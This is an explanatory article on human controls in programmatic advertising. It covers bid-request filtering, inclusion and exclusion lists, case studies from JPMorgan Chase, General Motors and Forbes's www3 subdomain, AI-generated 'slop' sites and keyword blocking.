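# Human controls in automated ad buying: site lists, private deals, supply paths and frequency caps

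## What a person sets and what the machine decides

In programmatic buying, software decides which ad slots to bid for and at what price. Each purchase is for one impression, a single showing of an ad to one viewer. An advertiser, or an agency working for it, sets up a campaign in a demand-side platform (DSP), the software that places the bids. A publisher (the owner of a website, an app or a television service) offers its slots through a supply-side platform (SSP, or exchange), which holds an auction for each slot as the viewer's page loads. All this takes a fraction of a second, so no person approves individual purchases. People set the software's limits beforehand: how much it may spend, whom it should reach, on which sites, through which sellers and how often.

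Before auctions for single impressions, traders bought ad space in bulk. They agreed with a publisher on a block of space, a price and dates, or went to an ad network, which pooled space from many publishers and offered only crude targeting. They then adjusted the orders by hand as delivery reports came in. According to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), Google's DoubleClick Ad Exchange, launched in 2009, was the first large-scale platform for bidding on single impressions.

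### The path of one ad slot

A bid request is the message that offers an ad slot to bidders. Adobe's *Behind the Curtain of a High-Performance Bidder Service* (2025), a post about how the company's own DSP works, includes a sample. The slot is a 300-by-250-pixel banner on an article page of example.com. Its floor, the lowest price the seller accepts, is $0.50 per thousand impressions (CPM). The viewer is in San Francisco on a Windows computer, and the request includes two identifiers for that viewer, one of which comes from the buyer's own numbering system. Bidders have 120 milliseconds to answer.

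The seller's side fills in these fields, and every later filter relies on them. If the message contains the wrong domain, the filter for forbidden sites checks the wrong domain. A DSP can verify a few things itself. Adobe's, for example, keeps a table that maps IP addresses to places and a copy of publishers' ads.txt files, in which each publisher lists the companies that may sell its ad slots.

The publisher's software usually calls several SSPs at once, so one slot can produce several requests that travel by different routes. Each SSP forwards its request to only some DSPs, and the DSPs that receive it check it against their campaigns. *Troubleshoot your deals and line items* lists the order of the checks in Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, which also reports how many impressions a campaign lost at each step. The software first discards slots that Google will not buy for anyone, such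 as traffic it classifies as invalid, slots from unauthorised sellers and pages with graphic violence. It then compares the request with the campaign's targeting, and after that with the ad itself, since a publisher may refuse an ad's size, language or product category.

An impression that passes all this is eligible, but the software still does not bid if doing so would break a frequency cap (a limit on how many times it may show an ad to one identifier in a given period), exceed the budget or run ahead of the spending schedule. Otherwise, the campaign competes first against other campaigns in the same DSP and then against other bidders at the exchange.

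The DSP filters ads before pricing them because filtering takes little computing. Adobe reports that its DSP handles more than 400 billion auctions a day and answers 95% of them in under 60 milliseconds. For each targeting value, such as "United States" or a particular type of ad, the system keeps a precomputed row of bits, one for every ad on the platform, which marks the ads that accept that value. When a request arrives, the software intersects the relevant rows to find the ads marked in all of them. It looks up the viewer's interest segments only for those ads, because that takes a call to a separate database. It then checks pacing, so that an ad with $100 to spend in a day does not spend it in one hour. A machine-learning model scores the remaining ads, and the best-ranked one becomes the bid. If no ads remain, the DSP does not bid. According to *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of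 First-Price Auctions* (2020), Verizon Media's DSP followed much the same sequence. It had 20 milliseconds to apply targeting, predict clicks or purchases, run an internal auction, cap the bid's value and make a final adjustment to the price.

At the pricing step a human setting stops working as a yes-or-no test and becomes a number in a formula:

bid = value of a click to the advertiser × probability of a click

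A person sets the value of an outcome such as a click, and a model estimates its probability for this viewer, slot and ad. In the example from *Finding Needle in a Million Metrics* (2016), a click is worth $2 and has a 1% chance, so the bid is $0.02, or $20 CPM. The same advertiser can meet the $0.50 CPM floor in Adobe's sample request on any slot where the model expects at least one click in 4,000 impressions. Lowering the value of a click to $1 raises that threshold to one in 2,000, so the advertiser can no longer bid on slots with expected rates between the two. The value a person sets therefore affects where the ads run, even if they don't choose specific sites.

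In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the DSP shades the bid, offering less than the slot is worth to the advertiser. After each auction, the SSP sent Verizon Media's DSP the lowest bid that would have won, and a model that the company retrained daily set the size of the cut.

According to Google's *Understand RTB breakout data*, Google's exchange also filters the bids it receives, removing those that violate its policies or the publisher's exclusions. The rest compete. If a winning ad never appears because the viewer has left the page or the ad has failed to load, Google does not bill for it.

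| Point on the path | What the software does | What people have set there |
|---|---|---|
| SSP chooses which DSPs receive the request | Drops requests by rule, by volume and by predicted interest | The DSP's staff: general filters and a volume limit. The publisher: blocked buyers |
| DSP's general checks | Removes invalid, unauthorised or unsuitable slots | The DSP's own policy |
| Campaign eligibility | Compares the request with the campaign's targeting | Audience, place and device; lists of sites; private deals; permitted exchanges and supply paths |
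| Delivery limits | Holds back bids that would exceed a limit | Frequency cap, budget, pacing |
| Price | Multiplies value by predicted response, then shades | Goal, value of a result, highest bid |
| Auction at the exchange | Removes barred bids and compares the rest | The publisher's floor price and exclusions |

Private deals (offers of slots to invited buyers on agreed terms) and supply paths (the chains of companies between publisher and buyer) both apply at the eligibility step. In Display & Video 360, the buyer chooses exchanges and deals under "inventory source". Nearly all the campaign settings narrow what a campaign can buy. Google's *About targeting in Display & Video 360* warns that a line item (Google's term for the unit of a campaign that carries its own targeting) will try to buy every impression the platform can offer if it has no targeting. Choosing France removes every other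 country, and choosing one audience category removes the others. Some products leave the advertiser little to set beyond a budget and a goal.

### Requests that never reach a campaign

Ad requests far outnumber the choices that people make about them. Matt Sattel, president of the SSP OpenX, said in Digiday's *OpenX redraws the SSP-agency relationship* that his company handles about 500 billion impressions a day and its competitors between 850 billion and a trillion. By "impressions" he meant offers of slots, not ads that anyone saw. OpenX's *A Software Suite for Building Better Advertising Solutions* also gives 500 billion, but calls them ad requests. That figure is the company's own count, and Sattel was arguing that his rivals' totals contain a good deal of duplication. Still, his range for competitors looks about right. PubMatic (2026), a competing SSP, reported processing 337 trillion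 impressions in 2025, or about 920 billion a day. OpenX's volume alone is nearly 6 million requests a second.

By comparison, Google's diagnostic report for one line item lists 21 reasons why targeting can reject an impression. One of them is an experiment that withholds traffic, which leaves 20 kinds of targeting setting. The frequency cap, budget, pacing and goal bring the total to 24. IQM, a smaller advertising platform, divides its reasons more finely and lists more than fifty, but some, such as an empty account balance, are not targeting choices. A site list is a single setting but may hold thousands of entries. Even so, a trader makes a few dozen decisions, and the software applies them to each request that arrives.

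Web publishers start roughly 30 million auctions a second, according to figures that Chris Kane, founder of Jounce Media, which studies the ad supply chain, gave at a September 2024 conference, reported in AdExchanger's *The Bidstream Is A Duplicative, Chaotic Mess* (2024). No DSP accepts all 30 million requests. The average DSP accepts about 3 million a second, so nine in ten web auctions never reach its campaigns.

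Many of the 30 million are repeated offers of the same slot. A DSP needs only one copy of each, so it may miss fewer than nine slots in ten. Kane doubts that the copies help. He argued in AdExchanger's *Attack Of The Clones* that every exchange forwards the same impressions because each ranks them by expected revenue.

On Google's exchange, for example, a firm that runs a bidder can define up to ten filter groups, as Google's *Set up pretargeting groups* explains. A request matches a group if it fits at least one of the firm's choices in every category the firm has set, such as coming from either the United States or Canada and also offering a given banner size. Google forwards only matching requests, up to a quota per second. According to Google's *Callout Quota System*, the effective quota is the smaller of the limit in the bidder's configuration and a limit that Google derives from the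 bidder's recent spending. Google drops matching requests above the quota, sometimes giving priority to those the bidder is likely to answer, based on the publisher, the ad format and whether the slot is on the web or in an app.

Microsoft's *QPS FAQ*, which covers the exchange Microsoft runs, gives an example of how severe a quota can be. Between 50,000 and 175,000 requests a second are available to a bidder, but its configuration allows only 1,000, and it receives between 400 and 1,000. At the peak, it receives less than 1% of the available requests. Microsoft chose these numbers to explain a setting, so they don't show what a typical bidder receives.

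Engineers at the DSP write these filters for all its advertisers together, and a trader running one campaign can neither inspect nor change them. PPC Land's *Traffic shaping* describes a newer arrangement from Amazon, and the same is true of it. Amazon's DSP publishes files of signals, and a small program inside the SSP uses them to forward or discard each request based on attributes such as publisher, country, ad size and device type. A control group of requests always goes through, so the DSP keeps receiving some unfiltered traffic. Even after this filtering, a DSP may still discard requests it has agreed to accept, to save computing.

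Not every exchange limits requests so tightly. Shianifar, Mramor and colleagues (2026) write in *Less Traffic, Better Outcomes* that exchanges typically forward nearly all eligible requests. On the platform where these Huawei researchers worked, fewer than 40% of the forwarded requests drew a bid. It handles somewhat more than 20 billion requests a day, about a twenty-fifth of OpenX's volume, which may be why it could forward so much. The researchers built a filter in which a model estimates, for each pair of request and DSP, how likely a bid is and how high it would be. The exchange then forwards the request with a probability that rises with the chance of a competitive bid.

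In a 20-day test, the filter was applied to one group of slots and three other groups were left unchanged. In the last 14 days, the exchange sent DSPs 34.2% fewer requests and its net revenue rose by 4.6%. Over the full 20 days, net revenue rose by 2.9%. So an exchange that forwards nearly every request has a financial reason to stop. Clicks rose by 3%, but the test did not measure what advertisers got for their money.

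Filters that learn from past bids also limit what a DSP can discover. If a DSP has mostly bought app inventory, SSPs send it mostly app inventory. Emily Kennedy, an executive at the agency Dentsu, told AdExchanger that minority-owned publishers often lose out because they generate too few bids. A trader can add such a site to a list of permitted sites, and the DSP will respect the list but receive few or no requests from the site. Buyers often turn to private deals for this reason. Google's pretargeting never applies to guaranteed deals, and a bidder can choose to receive requests for other private deals that its filters would otherwise remove.

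The advertiser has little chance of noticing any of this. PPC Land objects that no report lists the inventory that an exchange withheld. Google comes closest. Its report shows bidders how many impressions their filters removed and how many matching requests Google did not send. But it gives only totals by cause, without listing sites, and Google hides several sections from accounts that bid through another company's software.

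### Three questions to ask of any control

A control on a campaign screen is binding if it changes which impressions the software buys. It is nominal if the software does not enforce it or if enforcing it does not change the purchases. Three questions help to tell the two apart and to judge whether a binding control is worth having.

**Is it enforced?** Suppose a toy maker uploads a list of 300 forbidden sites and attaches it to its video campaign. A week later, a colleague starts a banner campaign and forgets to attach the list. The list is still in the account, but the banner campaign buys ads on the forbidden sites every day. Enforcement can also fail when every setting is correct, because the software can only check what the bid request contains. For example, if the request has no identifier for the viewer, the software can't count how often that person has seen the ad, so it can't apply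 a frequency cap.

A control can be perfectly enforced and still not change what the software buys. Suppose a ferry company sets a cap of 20 ads per person per day, but its budget is so small and its audience so large that nobody would have received more than three without the cap. The demand-side platform (DSP) checks the cap before each bid, but the cap never blocks one.

Reports of rejected requests are a poor guide to this second question. A campaign might have lost the auction for a rejected slot anyway, in which case the rejection made no difference. Requests also vary widely in value. On the platform that Shianifar and colleagues studied, the most valuable class of traffic made up 0.7% of requests and brought in 13.5% of net revenue, while the least valuable made up 96.4% of requests and brought in 63.5%. The share of requests a setting removes may therefore be very different from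 the share of spending it shifts. Measuring a setting's effect requires comparing the campaign's purchases with those it would have made without the setting, which can't be determined from a count of rejections.

**Do the changed purchases improve results?** In a third invented case, a bicycle retailer tests a list that limits its ads to 200 well-known sites. It randomly splits the country's regions into two halves, spends the same amount in each, and applies the list in only one. Ads cost $6 per thousand impressions (CPM) on the listed sites and $2 elsewhere, so the retailer shows a third as many ads in the regions with the list. Both halves produce the same number of orders. The list is binding, since it changes nearly every purchase, but it does not increase orders.

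The retailer might still keep the list. Some advertisers exclude sites because they do not want to fund them, whatever the effect on sales, and for that purpose the list only has to keep their ads off those sites.

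## Writing and maintaining an inclusion list

The bicycle retailer's 200 well-known sites make up an inclusion list, also called an allowlist or, in older sources, a whitelist. When a bid request arrives, the DSP checks its site or app against the list and drops the request if there is no match. Someone has to choose the entries, and the open web has far more sites than anyone can read.

### How far a campaign spreads without one

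The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, measured the spread for 21 of its members in its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), which covers $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. Another 46 members wanted to join but could not get their own records because of legal and other hurdles, so the 21 may be better organised than most advertisers.

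Their ads ran on an average of 44,000 websites and apps, with counts ranging from 3,627 to 222,534. The advertiser with the highest count accounts for nearly a quarter of the total, and without it the average falls to about 35,000. The ANA calls 44,000 the average for a campaign, but elsewhere calls it the average for a participating advertiser, which may run several campaigns. A 2020 audit by ISBA, the British advertisers' association, found an average of 40,524.

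Most of these sites received very few ads. Across the whole study, the 500 largest sites received 63% of impressions, the next 2,500 received 23%, and all the others received 14%. In a subset of the data, ads on those smaller sites were 12% less viewable (less likely to have appeared on a screen) than ads on the top 500, and the rate of invalid traffic, such as bots, was twice as high.

From this the ANA concluded that advertisers should choose 75 to 100 trusted sellers, which together would give them thousands of good sites. Six months earlier, its first report on the same study had suggested "a few hundred websites". The ANA based its advice on how concentrated the impressions were and on the quality figures from the subset. It did not test whether advertisers who followed the advice sold more, and its claim that small sites add little reach (the number of different people who see an ad)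 is only a hypothesis. Its later audits make the case for fewer sites less clear. In the third quarter of 2026, the better-performing advertisers bought from more sites than the rest, according to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*.

### From a delivery report to a list

A list usually starts with a report from the DSP that shows every site and app where the campaign ran, with the impressions, spending and results for each. Any trader can pull this report, but many advertisers never look at it. When the ANA surveyed its members in September 2023, 46% of respondents said their company tracked the number of sites in a typical campaign, 39% said it did not, and 15% did not know. The report covers only what the DSP bought, so it omits good sites whose requests the exchange withheld or for which the DSP bid too little.

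The trader then ranks the sites by spending and by result. Ranking by viewability or by the share of video ads that play to the end moves made-for-advertising (MFA) sites to the top. These sites exist mainly to show as many ads as possible to visitors they paid to attract, and they do badly on sales. Jounce Media estimates that an ad on an MFA site is at least 50% less likely than the internet average to get credit for a sale.

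Small numbers cause a second problem. If every visitor clicks independently and at the same rate, then

chance of no clicks = (1 − click rate)^impressions

Suppose one ad in 1,000 gets a click. An ordinary site that showed 500 ads has a 61% chance of getting no clicks. At 3,000 ads, the chance falls to 5%. Below roughly 3,000 impressions, then, a buyer can't tell from the report whether a site is bad or just small, so someone has to open the site and judge it. If one ad in 50,000 leads to an order, judging a site by its orders with the same confidence takes 150,000 impressions on that site.

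Next, the trader groups the surviving sites by owner. The ANA calls these owners sellers, meaning publishing companies such as Hearst that each represent dozens of websites. The study's 500 largest sellers took 93% of the spending. Digiday's *The ANA’s latest programmatic transparency audit confirms many open secrets* cites a Jounce estimate that 100 publishers take 80% of all programmatic money. A trader can review 100 companies individually, which would be impractical for 44,000 sites. The ANA suggests starting from Comscore's ranking of the 200 largest online properties or from Jounce's list of 100 "Bellwether" publishers. It also advises advertisers to keep only publishers that let an outside firm measure the ads.

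Familiar-sounding names are a poor guide when choosing sites. The ANA gives the example of "Herald Weekly", an MFA site with AI-generated content whose name could pass for a newspaper's. Choosing well-known names also favours large publishers. The ANA warns that cuts must be fair to small and minority-owned publishers, which already struggle to get their requests through the exchanges' filters.

With the sellers chosen, the trader has to decide what each entry on the list will be.

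| Entry | What it admits | What it costs in reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, by its account number at the exchange | Everything the publisher sells from that account | Least, because new sites come in automatically | Weak sites come in along with strong ones |
| Domain, such as example.com | Every page, and usually every subdomain | The publisher's other sites, until someone adds them | A poor section inside a good domain |
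| Subdomain, such as news.example.com | One part of a site | The rest of the site | Works only if the bid request carries the full address |
| App, by its store identifier | One app on one store | The same app on other stores, until someone adds each version | Easy to forget when the list starts from websites |

Reed Smith, a law firm that contributed to the ANA study, estimates that 75 to 100 sellers can provide up to 3,000 sites. In the ANA's data, the 3,000 largest sites received 86% of impressions, so a list of about that size would leave most of a typical campaign's delivery unchanged. This comparison is only approximate, because the chosen sellers' sites would not be the same as the 3,000 largest.

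### What the list costs

Before loading the list, the trader should calculate what share of last month's spending went to the sites on it. If it was 70%, the software now has to spend the other 30% on those sites too, which it can do by bidding higher or by showing more ads to the same people.

An advertiser that drops every MFA site and keeps the same budget would lose about 7% of its impressions, by a rough estimate from the ANA's figures. In the ANA's study, MFA sites took 15% of spending and 21% of impressions, so the other 85% of spending bought 79% of impressions. At those prices, the whole budget would have bought about 93% as many impressions as before. The estimate assumes that the other sites have enough space to sell at the same price.

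A company with several campaigns can share one list among them or write one for each. Suppose a furniture maker runs a brand campaign for expensive tables and a clearance sale. If both use a list strict enough for the brand campaign, the sale loses cheap sites where bargain hunters might buy. Two lists fit better, but they need twice as many reviews and give a trader one more chance to attach the wrong list or none. A workable compromise is a master list that applies to every campaign by default, with shorter lists drawn from it where a campaign needs them.

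An inclusion list also stops the software from finding new sites. The ANA suggests running 95% of activity through the list and leaving 5% for the open marketplace, the auctions that any buyer may enter. The advertiser can then add sites that meet its standards to the list. If the furniture maker spends $200,000 a month, it has $10,000 for testing. At a $5 CPM, that buys 2 million impressions, enough to show 3,000 ads on each of about 660 sites. But unless the trader limits spending per site, the software will concentrate the money on a few sites that look good early.

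### Who may change it, and when

Publishers and sales teams will ask for places on the list, so one named person should approve additions and record why each site is there. Reed Smith recommends writing the list and any permitted exemptions into the contract with the media agency. It also advises agreeing with DSPs and SSPs that the advertiser pays only for inventory on the list, and checking that any automatic-buying settings stay within it.

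The experts who advised the ANA agreed that advertisers should update inclusion lists monthly. In the 2023 survey, 45% of respondents did so, 15% updated more often, 15% updated less often, and 25% did not know. At each review, the trader compares a fresh delivery report with the list, investigates any site that isn't on it, and looks closely at listed sites where spending has jumped.

Someone should also open a sample of sites the way their readers do. According to the ANA, many MFA sites show a clean page to visitors who type in the address but fill it with ads for those who arrive from a paid link.

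### JPMorgan Chase's 5,000 sites

The best-known attempt to cut a site list by hand took place at the US bank JPMorgan Chase in March 2017. The New York Times had pointed out an ad linked to the bank on a site called Hillary 4 Prison, and several large advertisers were leaving YouTube because their ads had appeared beside offensive videos. According to WARC, a marketing information service, the bank checked the 400,000 website addresses that carried its ads over 30 days and found that only 12,000, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond an impression, such as a click. An employee then opened each of the 12,000 and removed 7,000 where the bank did not want to advertise, leaving 5,000.

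The activity filter discarded 97% of the sites without anyone looking at them, and some of those were surely decent sites too small to have earned a click in a month. The hand check then rejected 7,000 of the remaining 12,000 sites, all of which a list built on click data alone would have kept. At one minute per site, checking 12,000 sites takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time.

Kristin Lemkau, the bank's chief marketing officer, told the Times that "we haven't seen any deterioration on our performance metrics", but added that it had been only a few days. Marketing Dive reports that the cut had begun within the previous couple of days, and that the cost of impressions and the visibility of the ads had barely changed. Those figures don't measure new accounts or sales, and neither article describes a control group in which the bank kept buying on the old sites. The ANA's 2023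 study cites the case as a reduction "without any deterioration in performance metrics", but doesn't mention that only a few days had passed.

The cut may also have had little effect to detect, since most of the bank's impressions may already have run on a few thousand popular sites. In that case, removing the other 395,000 addresses would have moved little money. The press accounts don't give the removed sites' share of impressions. The bank acted mainly to keep its ads off sites like Hillary 4 Prison, and that reason stands even if results didn't change.

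Six months later, the list had doubled to about 10,000 sites, according to a spokesperson quoted in Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March, JPMorgan Chase has doubled*. MediaRadar, an outside tracker, also recorded growth, with 50% more sites carrying Chase ads in May than in April but only 6% more in August than in July. Ken Van Every of DataXu, a buying platform, guessed that publishers had flooded the bank with requests to join. He doubted that the extra 5,000 sites reached many new people, since the most popular sites were probably on the list already and have far more traffic than small ones.

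About a year after the cut, the bank was using software for part of the judging. Digiday's *‘It’s certainly never going to end’* describes an internal tool that graded individual YouTube channels for suitability. The bank had built it before returning to the platform after a six-month absence. In AdExchanger's *AI Needs Humans In The Lead, Not Just In The Loop* (2026), Melissa Bonnick, the bank's head of programmatic, argued that additional guardrails can make automation easier. Her point was about the strict rules that a financial company has to follow, and it doesn't show whether the bank still works from a hand-checked site list.

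### General Motors and the Chevrolet list

General Motors ran a more careful test in 2018. Its ads kept appearing on questionable sites despite its exclusion lists. According to the ANA, the company analysed its campaigns and found ads on more than 800,000 sites and apps, with 99% of the impressions on 28,000 of them. It then tested two inclusion lists at the same time, one with 15,000 entries and one with 4,000, and tracked metrics it had defined beforehand.

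In General Motors' tests, neither list hurt performance. After the company adopted inclusion lists alongside its exclusion lists, it also reported less invalid traffic, less activity on piracy sites and fewer people who saw its ads too often. This is stronger evidence than JPMorgan's results from its first few days, because General Motors defined its metrics beforehand and could not pick flattering ones afterwards. But the ANA does not give figures for the metrics, and it does not say how long the tests ran or whether a third group ran without a list.

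In 2026, General Motors revised the inclusion list for its Chevrolet brand. Digiday reports that advertising outcomes, which the company counted with data from its own websites, then rose 30%. The figure appears in one line among findings from Fiducia, which co-produces the ANA's quarterly audit. Digiday does not say which actions counted as outcomes, how long the company measured them or whether its spending changed, and it does not mention a comparison group.

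Without one, the 30% can't be credited to the list. Interest in cars rises and falls with new models, discounts and the time of year, and a larger budget would also produce more visits. A regional split like the bicycle retailer's, with the old list in one half and the new one in the other, would have shown whether the revision caused the rise. Even if it caused the whole rise, the figure would not show how Chevrolet would have done with no list, because it compares a new list with an old one.

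### Lists that let too much through

The 2018 figures from General Motors also show that a list can exclude most sites and still have almost no effect on where ads run. A list of the 28,000 sites that carried 99% of the company's impressions would have removed more than 770,000 others, over 96% of the total, but changed at most 1% of impressions. The share of past spending that a list removes is a better measure of its strictness than the number of sites it removes. A long list still has some use, because it prevents the software from moving money to new sites later.

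Entries also go out of date. Suppose a local newspaper closes, its web address lapses, and a new owner buys the address and fills the site with slideshows. Ads can still run there because a trader approved the site years earlier. Missing entries are harder to notice. A good site that opened last month gets no ads, and the delivery report doesn't show that it is missing. Marc Goldberg, then head of the brand-safety firm Trust Metrics, told Digiday when JPMorgan's list grew that neither kind of list is something to "set and forget".

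Checking a site's name does not help if the publisher runs a poor section under a good name. The research firm Adalytics described a second version of the Forbes website, at www3.forbes.com, in *Does Forbes operate "made for advertising" pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* (2024). Its pages were mostly lists and slideshows, such as "America's Top Colleges". More than 70% of its visitors came from paid ads on other sites, while over 90% of visitors to the main site came directly or through searches.

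A reader of an article on the main site might see 3 to 10 ads. On www3, Adalytics recorded more than 201 during a single visit to a 52-slide slideshow, including 27 for New York Times subscriptions. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, found a 700-word article that had become 34 slides with about 150 ads, compared with around seven on the original (reprinted in Nieman Lab, 2024). Both slideshows had roughly four ads a slide.

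An entry for forbes.com would have admitted these pages in any DSP that applies an entry to the whole domain, and so would a seller entry for Forbes. MFA sites often have bland, unrecognisable addresses, according to AdExchanger's *Hidden MFA*, but this one had a famous name. A manual check like JPMorgan's would probably have missed it too, because anyone who typed in www3.forbes.com landed on the ordinary site, and Forbes had told search engines not to index the slideshows. Adalytics found that the subdomain had been carrying ads since at least May 2017. JPMorgan Chase and General Motors, both known for cutting their site lists, were among the hundreds of advertisers whose ads it saw there. Adalytics does not say whether those ads came from campaigns with an inclusion list.

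### When the bid request carries the wrong name

A buyer could approve forbes.com and block www3.forbes.com, but Adalytics found that some buyers' ads still ran on the subdomain after they had blocked it. Some of the slots passed through a server owned by Media.net, an ad-tech company, and then to four exchanges (Microsoft's Xandr, TripleLift, PubMatic and Magnite). Somewhere along that route the "www3" dropped out of the address, so the bid requests offered the slots as ordinary Forbes pages. The DSPs checked the address against the buyers' settings, found no conflict and bid. Selling inventory under a false site name is called domain spoofing.

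Media.net said it had caused the fault by mistake, The Daily Beast reported. Forbes said the fault had affected only a small number of impressions. It also called the Journal's account "deeply misleading", according to TheWrap's *Forbes Caught Stuffing Digital Ads Meant for Dot-Com on Clickbait ‘Ghost’ Site*. The false addresses stopped on 22 March 2024, two days after Forbes first contacted Adalytics, and the subdomain closed on 2 April.

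Buyers had trouble working out how much www3 inventory they had bought. Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* reports that for five advertisers, between 10% and 28% of the Forbes.com impressions bought since 2022 had run on www3. Ebiquity, a media consultancy, put the subdomain's share of its clients' Forbes spending at 20%, but its strategy chief, quoted by Talking Biz News, said he could not be confident in the number because the bid requests misrepresented the inventory. Digiday reported that early checks at other agencies found 4% to 5% of individual clients' Forbes impressions on www3. These estimates cover all ads on www3, including those with correct addresses, so they don't contradict Forbes's claim that the mislabelling was small.

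Long routes make such errors more likely, because every company that passes a request along can alter or lose part of it. David Kohl, who runs the marketplace TRUSTX, told Digiday that each indirect hop between exchanges makes an inclusion list less reliable. His company sells publishers' inventory and profits when buyers avoid indirect routes, but the ANA gives the same warning about resellers. Forbes's ads.txt file would not have exposed the error, because it lists who may sell a slot, not which page the slot is on.

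A buyer can detect a false name by comparing the address in the bid request with the address that code inside the ad reads from the page once it loads for the same impression. Several verification firms, which advertisers hire to measure where their ads appear, already had code in ads on www3. Adalytics found that these firms were receiving data that could have alerted them to the mismatch. An advertiser with log-level data, a record of each impression, can run the comparison itself and flag every address missing from its list. One media buyer who read the Adalytics report in advance argued that buyers deserved refunds for every wrongly labelled impression. An advertiser whose contract limits payment to listed inventory has a much better chance of getting a refund.

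## Excluding sites, topics and keywords

While an inclusion list limits the software to approved sites, an exclusion list, or blocklist, lets it buy anywhere except the places listed. General Motors already had such lists when it found its ads on more than 800,000 sites and apps.

Advertisers can exclude sites, topics or keywords. To exclude sites, they list domains, apps or sellers' accounts, and the DSP drops any request that matches. They can also exclude topics such as violence or gambling, but only if someone has sorted pages by topic. Excluding a keyword, such as "shooting", keeps ads off pages that contain the word in their address or, with some tools, in their text.

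| Exclusion | What the software compares | Whose judgement it applies | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named site | Domain, app or seller account in the bid request | The advertiser's, the agency's or a list vendor's | Lets in sites that nobody has named yet |
| Category | A rating attached to the page | A vendor's or the platform's | Depends on which vendor rated the page |
| Keyword | Words in the page's address or text | Whoever chose the words | Blocks harmless pages that contain the word |

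A category lasts only as long as the platform offers it, and Google has removed some of its own.

### Before the bid and after the purchase

The DSP can apply all these exclusions before it bids. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for categories. A verification vendor collects a page's title and text, and its models assign the page a risk level for each of several topics. The vendor stores these ratings and shares them with the DSP, which does not bid if they exceed the advertiser's limits. This sharing happens between servers, so neither the publisher nor the reader sees it.

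This only works if the vendor has already scanned the page. Around 2020, Digiday reported that keyword tools scanned an article's address only at intervals, and a news story may draw most of its readers before the next scan. The advertiser must either skip unrated pages and miss fresh news, or bid without knowing what is on them. According to Digiday, DoubleVerify, a large verification vendor, wants to restrict keyword blocking to these "unclassified URLs".

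After the purchase, code delivered with the ad can read the page as it loads. In blocking mode, it shows a blank or neutral image instead of the ad. In monitoring mode, it lets the ad run and records the page. The code can also detect a mislabelled page, like those at Forbes, but the campaign has already won the slot by then, so blocking the ad keeps the brand off the page without moving the purchase to a better one.

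Ads can run on unsuitable pages even when a brand uses every layer of protection. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* describes a brand that paid for checks before the bid, keyword blocking and checks after the purchase, but whose ads still ran on pages with sexually explicit titles. A short list of words would have matched those titles, though a tool that reads only page addresses could miss such a page if its address didn't repeat the title. This is one brand's experience, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

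### Why an exclusion list runs late

New sites can sell ads to a campaign until someone finds them, judges them and adds them to the exclusion list. If 50 junk sites launch each week and each takes six weeks to reach the list, about 300 are available to the campaign at any time. That number stays the same as the list grows, and falls only if the delay gets shorter. A three-week delay would reduce it to about 150.

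Owners of blocked sites can also return by copying a template to a new domain that isn't on any list, and sellers can return under relabelled accounts. Text generators have made the pages nearly free to produce.

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry anti-fraud body, worked with the ANA and the data company Fiducia to estimate how much money such pages take, using records from the first quarter of 2026 (*TAG/ANA/Fiducia Analysis Quantifies Level of "AI Slop"*, 2026). TAG defined AI slop as low-value content that AI mass-produces to earn money, with little or no human input. The definition excludes automated sports scores and articles that a person has edited.

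The estimate is 1.3% to 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web. For the lower figure, the company Mobian evaluated pages as they appeared to readers, covering $14.8 million of spending, and people checked the pages it flagged. For the higher figure, the company DeepSee classified whole domains, covering $34 million. A domain-level count may include decent pages on a flagged site, which could explain part of the gap.

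Advertisers vary widely around the average, from 0.11% of spending for one to 13.84% for another. On a $1 million budget, those shares would be $1,100 and $138,400.

The advertiser at the upper end would have seen no warning in standard quality reports. The AI pages had less invalid traffic than other inventory (0.05% against 0.32%) and higher viewability (77.2% against 74.9%). After the analysts adjusted for whether the ads could be measured, the pages were graded as premium more than 70% of the time. They also cost more, at $7.08 per thousand verified impressions against $6.15. A trader who excludes the sites with the worst scores would still buy ads on most of these pages and might spend more on them.

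About 30% of the AI inventory was on templated sites, compared with 1.2% of the rest. On domains the analysts called unknown, one impression in 27 was AI slop, while known publishers had practically none. So a list of known publishers would have kept nearly all of it out, whereas an exclusion list would have needed 11,552 domains, plus each new clone.

TAG also reports that 88% of the AI inventory counted as MFA, so existing MFA lists might catch most of it. But TAG puts all MFA sites at 1.1% of spending, and 88% of the higher estimate for AI content is 2.1%, nearly twice as much. The percentages must use different definitions or bases, so the 12% that TAG says current tools miss is also uncertain.

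Exclusion can still work once buyers agree on what to exclude. MFA sites took 15% of spending in the ANA's 2023 study, when the industry had only begun to single them out, and a much smaller share in the later sample. The two samples cover different advertisers, and some MFA owners may have become harder to recognise, but a drop of that size suggests that buyers did move money away from these sites.

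### The Reuters test of keyword lists

Keyword blocking doesn't require knowing the site, so it can block a page published a minute ago. The usual tool looks for listed words in the page's address. A list that includes "shot" blocks an address that ends in "film-shot-in-new-york". If the tool searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, "arms" also blocks "farms".

Reuters and the verification vendor Integral Ad Science (IAS) measured how many suitable pages keyword lists would block, as reported in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*. They used only pages that IAS's own software had cleared, and IAS counted how many of those addresses would have triggered a typical keyword list. The software models the meaning and tone of the text, and IAS says it checked Reuters' main site against 12 standard safety topics at a medium risk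 threshold.

In the news section, tested in June, 54% of pages would have been flagged. In the lifestyle section, tested in September, only 4.27% would have been, but those pages carried 13.5% of the section's ad impressions, about three times the average per page. One was an article on the filming of "The Devil Wears Prada 2", whose address contained "shot".

For news, AdExchanger gives only the share of addresses. The share of impressions could be higher or lower than 54%, and IAS's chief product officer, Srishti Gupta, cautioned against treating the two as the same. Reuters and IAS ran no test campaign, so the figures describe what a list would have done, not what any advertiser lost. Neither account gives the full list of words, although the result depends heavily on which words are chosen. IAS estimates that replacing just seven of the most common keywords with its own topic filters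 would cut blocked content by 58%.

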